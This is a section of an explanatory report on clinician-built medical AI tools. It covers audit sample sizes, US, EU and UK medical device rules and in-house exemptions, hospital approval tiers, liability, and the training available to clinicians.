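The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare errors. Suppose a summariser makes a serious error in 1% of its summaries, and a doctor checks 100 chosen at random. The chance that none of the 100 contains a serious error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The check would then find nothing wrong, although a hospital that produces 500 summaries a day would have about five serious errors daily.

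| Notes checked, with no serious error found | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Highest true rate that is still plausible (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |

The first row matches a published result. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, reviewers found no errors in 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, but 24 answers are too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten.

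The table's figures also hold only if the doctor notices every serious error. If the doctor catches only 80% of them, the chance of finding none in 100 notes rises to 45%. A hospital that checks 100 notes a month would need three months to reach 300, and it would have to start again if the supplier changed the model before then.

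## Medical device law and hospital approval for clinician-built models

A model that passes its audit may still need a regulator's approval before staff can use it on patients. Whether it does depends mainly on its intended purpose. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The same test applies regardless of who built the model or how long it took.

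Suppose an emergency physician uses a coding agent to build a pneumothorax model that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The model isn't a medical device if the physician uses it only to show students how thresholds work, but the same model becomes one once it reorders real patients' X-rays.

Labelling the model "for research only" may not keep it outside medical device law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from labels, advertising, spoken statements and circumstances, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). The coding agent in the Zhao study has to describe every model as a research product. But if the physician knows that colleagues use the model on patients and keeps supplying it, the FDA could count that as evidence of a medical purpose.

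The physician can't pass the role of manufacturer to the coding agent either. When one party specifies a medical app and another only writes the code, the FDA treats the party that wrote the specification as the manufacturer. It doesn't treat companies that only provide development tools as manufacturers. By that reasoning, the manufacturer is the physician who described the model, not the company behind the agent.

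### United States: image analysis and the practitioner exemption

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that took its current form on 29 January 2026, interprets that exclusion. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
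2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray model fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, even though a radiologist still reads every X-ray and the model only changes their order. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the researcher Bill Lotter expects the new guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI because it analyses images.

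Software that works from the radiologist's written report has a better chance of qualifying for the exclusion. One program the FDA lists as not a device combines a patient's age and sex with a report of low bone density and small fractures, then lists follow-up options for the doctor to consider. However, a program that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs an urgent transfer is a device, because its output is specific and time-critical. Software that detects sepsis from the patient's record and sends an alert is also a device. A chatbot that advises patients directly can't qualify, because the third criterion requires the user to be a health professional.

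A doctor whose model is a device may still be exempt from registering as a device maker. The exemption, 21 CFR 807.65(d) in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, covers licensed practitioners who make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice". When the device is software, the FDA doesn't treat these practitioners as manufacturers, so they don't have to register, list the product or submit it for review before use.

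In its example, Dr. XYZ makes an app that records a patient's electrocardiogram through a smartphone. Dr. XYZ may give the app to patients and let other physicians in the same group practice do the same. The exemption no longer applies if Dr. XYZ promotes the app for general use by other physicians.

The exemption doesn't change what the software is, and it doesn't require or certify any testing. It covers "licensed practitioners", so whether a nurse qualifies may depend on what the nurse's licence allows. It is also unclear how far the exemption protects a hospital. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, an analysis by lawyers that predates the 2026 guidance, distinguishes between a physician who designs a model for their own practice and a hospital that hires engineers to build one with physicians' advice. The lawyers think the physician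 should be safe from FDA regulation but the hospital probably isn't.

The emergency physician's case falls between these. A coding agent did the engineers' work, but the model changes the order of X-rays for the whole hospital. That goes well beyond Dr. XYZ's app, so the hospital should get legal advice or ask the FDA before turning the model on.

Two other exemptions are limited. People who make devices only for research, teaching or analysis don't have to register, but a study on patients may come under separate rules for investigational devices. eCFR's *Exemption from premarket notification* covers custom devices, such as one made for a patient named in a doctor's order. A model that scores everybody's X-rays is not a custom device in that sense.

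### European Union: the in-house rule

Diagnostic software in the EU usually needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and an outside body normally has to assess the software first. Article 5(5) exempts health institutions, but not individual doctors, from most of the MDR for devices they make and use only on their own premises, if they meet certain conditions.

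| Condition | What it means for the X-ray model |
|---|---|
| The device stays within one legal entity | A separate hospital can't use it |
| The hospital has a suitable quality management system | It follows written procedures for building, testing and correcting the model |
| No equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs well enough | It compares the model with commercial software and records why that isn't sufficient |
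| The device meets the relevant safety and performance requirements | It has a risk analysis and test results |
| The hospital publishes a declaration | It names itself, identifies the model and explains any requirement the model doesn't fully meet |
| The hospital keeps documentation and reviews experience | It can show a regulator the design and performance data, and it corrects faults |

The EU exemption for in-house devices doesn't cover industrial-scale production, and individual countries can add restrictions. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* describes the 20-page official guidance on applying it.

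The third condition is the hardest for this model to meet, because companies already sell pneumothorax software. Saving money wouldn't be enough reason to make another. The hospital would need evidence about its own patients, for example that the commercial product misses too many small pneumothoraces in people lying on their backs. An audit of the commercial product could provide the best argument for building a new one, or show that none is needed.

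The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would change the MDR and the IVDR, which covers laboratory tests. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, a hospital could transfer an in-house device to a legally separate institution if this served public health, and would have to report less to the authorities. For laboratory tests, according to the laboratory medicine association LabMed, both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable, and the receiving hospital would have to report any incident to the one that made it.

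Legal commentaries differ on the proposed change to the third condition. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that hospitals would no longer have to show that no equivalent device exists. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* mentions this only for laboratory tests. An X-ray model isn't a laboratory test, so the hospital may still have to meet the condition.

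None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. EU governments also have to agree.

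The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include medical devices (National Law Review). For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, they apply from 2 December 2027.

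The AI Act's high-risk product category covers devices that need an outside assessment. A model that stays within the in-house exemption doesn't need one, so it may not count as high-risk. The Commission's device proposal would also amend the Act's list of product laws, which could again change whether such a model counts as high-risk.

### United Kingdom: a safety case for local software

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks at what the software is for, so the X-ray model is a medical device there too. In Great Britain, though, the device regulations mainly cover products placed on the market, so a National Health Service (NHS) trust that makes a device and uses it only on its own patients has generally fallen outside them. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, including Article 5(5). Britain has been revising its regulations, so a trust should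 confirm the current position with the MHRA.

The English NHS has two clinical safety standards that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 is for the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 is for the organisation that puts it into use. A trust that builds its own model has to meet both.

Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The team lists hazards in a log and explains in a safety case report why the remaining risk is acceptable. For the X-ray model, one hazard is that staff start treating unflagged X-rays as normal, and another is that the program attaches a result to the wrong patient. For the first, the log would record how likely and how harmful it is, what the trust has done about it (such as displaying "not yet read" on every unflagged X-ray), and who checks that the measure works.

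The two standards separate faults in the software from faults in how a hospital uses it. This separation is lost if the same physician writes both safety cases, so somebody else should at least review the one on hospital use. Ong and colleagues also suggest starting from the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a checklist that includes clinical safety, data protection and security.

### When the model is shared, sold or retrained

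A model that was legal at one hospital can become illegal when somebody emails it to another.

| Change | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with a separate hospital | Practitioner exemption probably no longer applies | In-house exemption doesn't allow it; the proposed reform would in justified cases | Device regulations may apply; the new hospital needs its own DCB0160 assessment |
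| Sold | Full device rules | Full device rules | Full device rules |
| Retrained for the same use | Exemption can continue | Hospital updates its documentation and test results | Trust updates its safety cases |

Sharing a model within one organisation is easier, but not automatically allowed. Under US rules, a transfer between sites of the same parent company isn't commercial distribution, according to Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 807*. This helps hospital networks, but doesn't establish that every site is part of the physician's own "practice". In the EU, two hospitals can share a name and logo but be separate legal entities. Giving the model away doesn't avoid the problem, because EU law also covers free products.

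Retraining a model creates a new version, and the old version's test results don't apply to it. A company that significantly changes an approved device may need another review. To avoid repeated reviews, the FDA accepts plans in which the company describes future changes and how it will test them. Solicitors Journal reports that the European Commission wants to allow such plans in the EU. A hospital that uses an exemption has no outside reviewer to agree a plan with, but it can still write one and follow it.

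The model's purpose can also change without any retraining. If the radiology department gets busy and stops reading unflagged X-rays on the same day, it is effectively using the model to rule out disease instead of to set priorities. The earlier approval no longer covers that use.

### Three tiers and the Cataract Calendar

The law gives little guidance on the many small tools that aren't medical devices. Ong and colleagues propose sorting these tools into three tiers, with more checks for those that affect more people.

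| Tier | What it covers | Who tests it | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Personal tool | Used only by its maker, with no patient data or effect on clinical decisions | The maker | Basic notes on the prompts and logic |
| 2. Team workflow tool | Used by a team; may affect care indirectly | The maker, with a second person reviewing the logic | Named maintainer; IT or information governance team informed |
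| 3. Patient-facing or decision tool | Used by patients, handles identifiable data, or can directly influence clinical decisions | Formal validation, with help from a professional developer | Hospital review before use; device rules probably apply |

A tier 3 tool also needs full development records and a list of all its software components. The X-ray model belongs in tier 3 once it scores a real patient, even if its maker is the only user. A program that drafts discharge letters from identifiable notes also belongs there, although it may not be a medical device.

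The tiers indicate how much effort a project needs, but they can't replace the legal test. Ong and colleagues place an image segmentation tool in tier 2, where they think device rules probably won't apply. But the FDA counts software that measures or outlines a suspected nodule on a scan as analysing a medical image. A segmentation tool could sit in tier 2 if it is used for teaching, but not if it measures tumours to guide treatment.

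The Cataract Calendar is a useful test case because its tier changes. Staff enter which eye the surgeon operated on, the date and whether the patient has diabetes, and the program prints a month-by-month calendar showing which eyedrops to take after surgery and how often. Electronic monitoring studies have found that patients take on average only half of their doses after eye surgery.

Ong and colleagues place the prototype in tier 2, moving towards tier 3 as it reaches patients. They have already collected patients' comments and plan to make the pilot opt-in. They are moving the prototype from Lovable to another no-code platform. The move is a reason to repeat the tests, since a date calculation that was right on one platform could be wrong on the other.

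The scheme works here because the team knows that patients will use the calendar. It works less well when a tool's use changes gradually. Suppose a nurse prints a calendar for one confused patient, colleagues start doing the same, and a year later every patient gets one. The tool entered tier 3 with the first printout, even though no single step looked like a launch.

Another, less obvious change would be for the program to start helping to decide treatment. If the surgeon chooses the drops and the program only lays out the dates, it is close to a printed prescription. But it is much more likely to be a medical device if it chooses a longer course because somebody ticked "diabetes". The team also hopes to adapt the calendar for long-term treatments and other kinds of surgery, and each adaptation would need its own check.

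A department can catch such drift by agreeing on events that trigger a new review. Good triggers are the first real patient record, the first user other than the maker, the first output a patient sees, and the first time the tool makes a recommendation instead of only displaying information.

### How a hospital approves and tracks these tools

At Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital network with its own no-code platform, staff can train and test a model without the AI governance board's approval, but they need it before the model affects care. This makes it easier for clinicians to try out ideas that may fail.

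A hospital also has to control what happens after approval. The university hospital in Brussels tests its record assistant in stages before each update, and the same approach would suit a retrained X-ray model.

A hospital needs a register with an entry for each of its tools. The entry for the X-ray model might read: "Version 3. Moves adults' chest X-rays up the queue; radiologist reads all. Owner: emergency department. Maintainer: named physician, with a deputy. Approved March 2026 after a four-month silent trial. Switch off if monthly sensitivity falls below 80%. Review after any retraining or change of scanner." If the physician leaves, the hospital still knows that the model exists and who can turn it off.

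The approval process has to be quick for low-risk tools, or clinicians will avoid it. If a committee takes six months to review a date calculator, clinicians will probably not tell it about the next one. A hospital could ask for a one-page form for tier 2 tools and do a full review only for tier 3.

### Who answers for harm

If the X-ray model misses a pneumothorax and the patient dies, the treating clinician and the hospital may both be responsible. The clinician still has to meet the usual standard of care, and the model's failure to flag the X-ray is a weak defence if a reasonable doctor would have looked at it anyway. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may itself be negligent if it let staff use an untested model or ignored reports of missed cases.

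The physician who built the model may be held responsible for its design as well as for treating the patient. Insurance that covers clinical work may not cover making software for other people, so the physician should get a written answer about coverage from the hospital and the insurer before colleagues start using the model. A record of the threshold, the test results and the approval shows what the physician and hospital knew when they turned the model on.

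A supplier that sells a finished device can be liable for defects in it. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. It is much less clear how this would apply to a model that a public hospital made for itself.

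Companies that supply only a component often try to avoid this responsibility, as Google does in its terms for MedGemma. A hospital that buys a finished device may be able to hold the supplier responsible, but one that adapts an open model takes on much of the supplier's role itself.

### Should local tools be exempt?

Ong and colleagues argue that medicine has a "long tail" of software problems too specialised or too minor for a company to solve, and that full device rules would make many local solutions impossible. A company can spread the cost of a quality system and an outside assessment over hundreds of customers, whereas a hospital may have only a few dozen patients who would benefit. European laboratory specialists make a similar case about rare diseases, where they think the current EU conditions have harmed in-house testing.

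Health Law Advisor counters that good intentions don't make a model accurate, and that the FDA's role is to provide an outside check. State medical boards supervise doctors but aren't set up to review software, so if the FDA stays out, there may be no outside check at all. Health Law Advisor also points out that local practices can grow into industries. For example, hospitals began cleaning and reusing single-use devices to save money, and the FDA eventually regulated those hospitals as manufacturers. The FDA has had less success with tests that laboratories develop themselves, because a federal court struck down its rule on them in 2025.

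Small scale limits how many patients a bad tool can harm but also makes the harm harder to detect, because a clinic with few cases takes longer to notice a decline in the tool's performance. The builder's own tests aren't a sufficient safeguard either, because many published models turned out to have flawed scores.

An exemption that depends on evidence is the better compromise. The US practitioner exemption depends on where a doctor uses the model and requires no test results. The EU rule at least requires the hospital to document performance, publish a declaration and correct faults, although a regulator may never look at the documents. Dropping the EU requirement to show that no equivalent product exists would remove an obstacle to useful tools without weakening those safeguards.

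These conditions favour large hospitals, which are more likely to have a statistician and a safety officer. A small hospital that can't meet the conditions would usually do better to buy a model that others have tested, then check it on its own patients.

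## Training for clinicians, and who is able to take part

Splitting data by patient or running a silent trial protects patients only if somebody at the hospital knows to ask for it. Clinicians can learn about such safeguards from courses, tutorials, fellowships and short events, but these teach different skills. Some teach people to read a study critically or audit a system the hospital has bought, while others teach them to train a model or build an application. A clinician who has learned one of these skills may know little about the others.

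### Courses for four abilities

*An Introduction to AI for Clinicians* (Lee, Carter and colleagues, 2026) provides a free tutorial for clinicians who want to understand models without building one. One example lists seven patients' levels of a drug that can damage the kidneys, their measured kidney function and a model's predictions. Averaging the squares of the model's errors gives about 51, and training means adjusting the model to make that number smaller. Someone who has followed this example can make more sense of a study's methods section.

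The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) aims its certificate at radiologists who must evaluate and monitor AI tools. RSNA's *Foundational AI Certificate Program* (2026) lists data curation, ethics and clinical use among its subjects. The NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI goes further by placing each fellow in a team introducing AI at a British hospital. Its curriculum includes regulation and evaluation, according to NHS Education for Scotland's *NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI*.

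Thirunavukarasu's tutorial takes clinicians through a no-code imaging project, from collecting images to deploying the model. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) describes a course where radiology residents trained models themselves. Each class began with a 10-to-15-minute lecture, and the residents spent the rest of the time building models.

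Courses on building applications are newer. *Clinician-Led Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Singh, Balavignesh S and colleagues, 2026) offers a five-level tutorial that starts with simple chatbots and ends with coding assistants. Participants in Harvard Chan School's *Building AI Solutions to Transform Health Care* define a problem, write a requirements document and make a prototype. *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a longer course run by Asan Medical Center in Seoul. Participants learned to connect language models to hospital documents and databases, then spent three weeks building a prototype in teams.

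| Ability | Example | Length | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a study | Tutorial by Lee and colleagues | One article | Free |
| Auditing a purchased system | RSNA certificate | Six modules | $425 to $725 |
| Auditing a purchased system | NHS fellowship | Two days a week for a year | None in a funded place, which covers salary |
| Training a model | Tutorial by Thirunavukarasu | One article | Free, though many of the tools charge |
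| Training a model | Residents' course | Three two-hour classes, plus homework | Not reported |
| Building an application | Harvard course | Four days online | $2,600 in 2026 |
| Building an application | Asan course | 56 hours over eight weeks | None; a national programme paid |

The RSNA modules took about three hours each when the certificate began in 2022, according to Health Imaging's *RSNA launches its first imaging AI certificate program*.

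Datathons let clinicians and data scientists combine their skills on one dataset for a few days, usually in mixed teams that present their results at the end. A doctor can explain why a blood test is missing for half the patients and watch a data scientist decide how to split the records into training and test sets. The format suits data that people can share legally, such as the datasets on PhysioNet. But teams have little time for external validation, so a datathon model is best treated as an exercise.

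### What the studies measured

Woods and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of AI training for healthcare workers, covering about 2,160 learners. Most of the studies asked participants how they felt about the course or about AI.

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Reactions to the course | 19 |
| Attitudes, including confidence | 21 |
| Knowledge or skills | 6 |
| Behaviour at work | 2 |
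| Changes in the organisation or benefits to patients | 0 |

The results were mostly positive, but confidence is a poor measure of safety. A doctor who feels more able to judge a model after a one-day course, without being any better at it, may be more dangerous than before. The courses lasted less than a week in 44% of the studies, and only a third covered safe use and critical appraisal.

The six studies that tested knowledge or skills provide better evidence, although their tests covered different things, such as understanding AI, applying it or knowing its ethics. None of the outcomes in the review measured whether participants could find a planted fault in a model. The review's search ended in August 2024, so a later study may have tested this.

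The Asan course ran in autumn 2025, and participants rated their own ability in surveys. On a five-point scale, their average rating of their AI knowledge rose from 2.34 to 3.40. Their average rating of how well they could use AI in their own jobs rose from 1.95 to 2.77, which is still below the midpoint. The study had no comparison group, and the surveys were anonymous, so Baek and colleagues couldn't track how each person's ratings changed. Nineteen of the 83 participants didn't answer the second survey.

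Eleven of the 12 teams presented a working prototype, and one of these, a tool that searches hospital documents, has been in pilot use since May 2026. This shows that the course can lead to useful software, but it is weaker evidence of what clinicians can do alone, because only nine of the 83 participants were clinicians, 48 were IT specialists, and each team was built around an existing IT group. The judges scored the prototypes on technical use of AI, user experience, completeness and stability, and clinical applicability. They did not score security or accuracy across patient groups separately.

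The closest thing to a planted-fault test is an experiment that wasn't about training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Medical expertise reduced the effect of the wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

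Researchers could test training in a similar way, by giving clinicians several models, each with its test report and a file of predictions. Some models would have a planted fault, such as the same patients appearing in both the training and test sets. Others would be sound, so that people who suspect every model don't get a high score. If 30% of untrained clinicians and 60% of trained ones found the fault, a trial with 40 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 80 people would be fewer than the number who enrolled at Asan.

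### Should clinicians learn to build?

In Harvard Chan School's *The Hard Part Isn’t Vibe Coding*, Heather Mattie, who studies algorithmic bias at Harvard, says the aim of training is to produce leaders who "won't be fooled by a demo", not to turn clinicians into coders. They need what she calls "build literacy", the ability to specify a problem, ask about accuracy, safety and fairness before a pilot, and know who is responsible when the system fails. Mattie also warns that plain English hides assumptions. A clinician who asks for a tool that predicts missed appointments may not notice that they have already chosen which patients count and which outcome matters.

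Ong and colleagues want clinicians without technical training to build AI tools, and offer them a way to do it responsibly. Others argue more clearly that building also teaches clinicians about AI. Thirunavukarasu expects no-code tools to improve clinicians' understanding of AI through hands-on practice, and Baek and colleagues designed the Asan course on the premise that development experience is the fastest way to understand AI agents. Nassehi, the Norwegian doctor who built and then abandoned a chatbot, now doubts that language models are suitable for triage, meaning deciding how urgently patients need care. Nassehi treats this as a hypothesis, but the doubt is useful to have before buying such a system.

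In Pursuit's *I’m a GP who’s built 10 apps*, a family doctor argues that not being a coder is an advantage. The doctor made most of the apps in two or three days each. Not being a coder may be an advantage when making a patient's checklist or a personal to-do list, but one of the apps checks a GP's management plan against guidelines, and a hidden mistake there could affect treatment.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Harvard Chan School's *Beyond Vibe Coding*, which describes the 2027 edition of the building course, lists Mattie as one of three people running the course's hands-on sessions. It also states that the course does not replace clinical, security or engineering review. Both sides therefore think clinicians should try building. They differ more on whether the main result is the prototype or the clinician's judgement.

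Training should start with judgement, because building a model teaches some lessons much better than others. A clinician who builds a tool soon discovers how much the result depends on the request and the labels. Data leakage is harder to learn this way, since a leak produces an excellent score and the builder sees no reason to look further. A course could address this by having clinicians create a leak on purpose. They would train a model with each patient's images scattered across the training and test sets, note the high score, then split the images by patient and watch the score fall. The exercise takes an afternoon and teaches both building and auditing.

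Health Innovation Network's *Fellowship in Clinical AI* (2023) evaluated the NHS fellowship's first group of 11 fellows, mainly through interviews. Fellows, supervisors and staff all stressed that the programme should train clinicians to help AI spread through the health service, not to become AI technicians. The fellows still valued a basic technical understanding. All said they would recommend the programme, but the evaluation didn't test their skills.

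### Who has the time, money and data

Lack of time may exclude more clinicians than price does. Of the 93 people who took one 12-week online course in the Woods review, 28 completed it. At Asan, some clinicians and researchers used annual leave to attend, while the hospital released IT and health-information staff from their duties. The NHS fellowship avoids this problem by covering two days of salary a week, but it has few places. Scotland is funding four in the group that started in August 2026, and clinicians in some other parts of the UK can't get a funded place, according to Digital Health's *Clinical AI fellowships to bring clinicians and industry together*.

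Clinicians from abroad can join the fellowship through a full-time programme that also includes a clinical placement. The programme cost £80,000 for 2025–26, according to *Dual International Clinical AI Fellowship* from Guy’s and St Thomas’. A hospital or government would usually have to pay this fee.

The tools can be cheap. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi describe a researcher who built a program for analysing proteins with four prompts, in under ten minutes and for less than two dollars. A session with a coding agent that trains an image model can cost about the same, and some simple models need no graphics card. Regular use costs more. evestel, a developer of health-data software, spent $2,800 in a first year of vibe coding (*$2,800, 21 repos, 24 stars*). A hospital in a rich country might easily afford that, but it is a serious expense for a clinic that struggles to buy medicines.

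Data can be harder to get than software. PhysioNet's free records come mostly from well-funded hospitals, and users in some countries can't access all of them. A clinic elsewhere still needs its own labelled cases to test whether a model works there, and labelling them takes just as long if the software subscription is cheaper.

Language is another barrier, because the tutorials and the Harvard, RSNA and NHS programmes are in English. Woods and colleagues left out studies published in other languages, so their review may miss some of the training in poorer countries.

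Several courses come from middle-income countries. In India, a multi-day workshop led to better scores on a test of AI ethics, a three-month course had 395 learners, and two free webinars reached 621 people. After a one-hour lecture in Brazil, participants were less worried about AI. Free lectures and webinars can reach many more people than a fellowship, but these results don't show that anyone learned to build or audit a model.

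People may also start using AI long before they get any training. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found widespread use of AI but weak habits of checking its output. Respondents with formal training in research methods disclosed their use of AI more consistently. The survey relied on self-reports and doesn't represent all doctors in the country.

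Doctors at Nanfang Hospital in China, another middle-income country, did build working prototypes without knowing how to code, including the childbirth simulator that saves teachers time. But Nanfang is a large hospital with a platform from Huawei, so a rural clinic couldn't easily do the same.

### Cheap tools from a few suppliers

Supporters argue that these tools spread a skill that used to belong to engineers. Critics can reply that clinicians then depend on the few companies that own the tools. This dependence is more serious if the finished product can't work without the supplier.

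In 2023, Thirunavukarasu listed 13 platforms that could train an image model without code. Nine charged for use, and six ran only on the supplier's servers. Only six let users export a model without restrictions; the others limited export to certain devices or didn't allow it. A clinic that couldn't export its model would lose it if the clinic could no longer afford the platform or the company closed the service, as Google has since done with AutoML for text and video.

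The same list included five free tools that required code, all of which ran on the user's own computer and allowed export. A coding agent can now write that code, so clinicians with little programming knowledge can use these tools. They still depend on the company behind the agent, but mainly while building the model. If that company later raises its prices or stops serving their country, the finished model keeps working, although repairing or retraining it may become difficult.

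An application that sends each request to a company's language model depends on that company. A price rise could force a hospital to stop using a discharge letter tool that works well, and a new version of the model could suddenly change the tool's letters. The Asan course partly addressed this problem by giving participants a secure internal system with language models running on the hospital's own computers, in addition to three months of paid subscriptions. A hospital can keep using such a system after the subscriptions end if it can afford the machines and the staff to run them.

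Cheap tools let more people make a first version, even in places with few engineers. They help much less with keeping a tool running and checking it, which still takes money, local data and trained people. A hospital with a small budget can depend less on its supplier by keeping the data, code, trained weights and test cases on its own computers. Before relying on an application, it can also run the test cases with a second supplier's model or an open one. If the results are much worse, the hospital knows it can't easily switch.

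### Skills for a safe builder and a safe auditor

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* lists skills that clinicians need, such as interpreting calibration and checking alerts for differences between patient groups. It adds that employers and courses seldom require or test the skills needed for an independent evaluation. A course could test each of the skills below with a practical exercise.

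| Role | Skill | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Trace the data to the people who collected them | Training on records that may not come from real patients |
| Builder | State what staff know at the moment of prediction | A sepsis model that relies on antibiotics given for sepsis |
| Builder | Keep each patient in one set, and leave the test set alone | A model that recognises patients and scores 95% on made-up diagnoses |
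| Builder | Use only code that they or a colleague can explain | A patient database that anyone can open |
| Auditor | Work out the positive predictive value on the local ward | An alert that is nearly always false |
| Auditor | Label cases without seeing the model's output | Radiologists who agree with a wrong suggestion |
| Auditor | Read the errors and compare groups of patients | A pneumothorax model that misses patients without a chest drain |
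| Auditor | Judge whether there are enough cases | Approval of a tool because 24 answers contained no mistakes |
| Auditor | Agree in advance who can switch the model off, and when | A failing model that stays in use because nobody is responsible for it |
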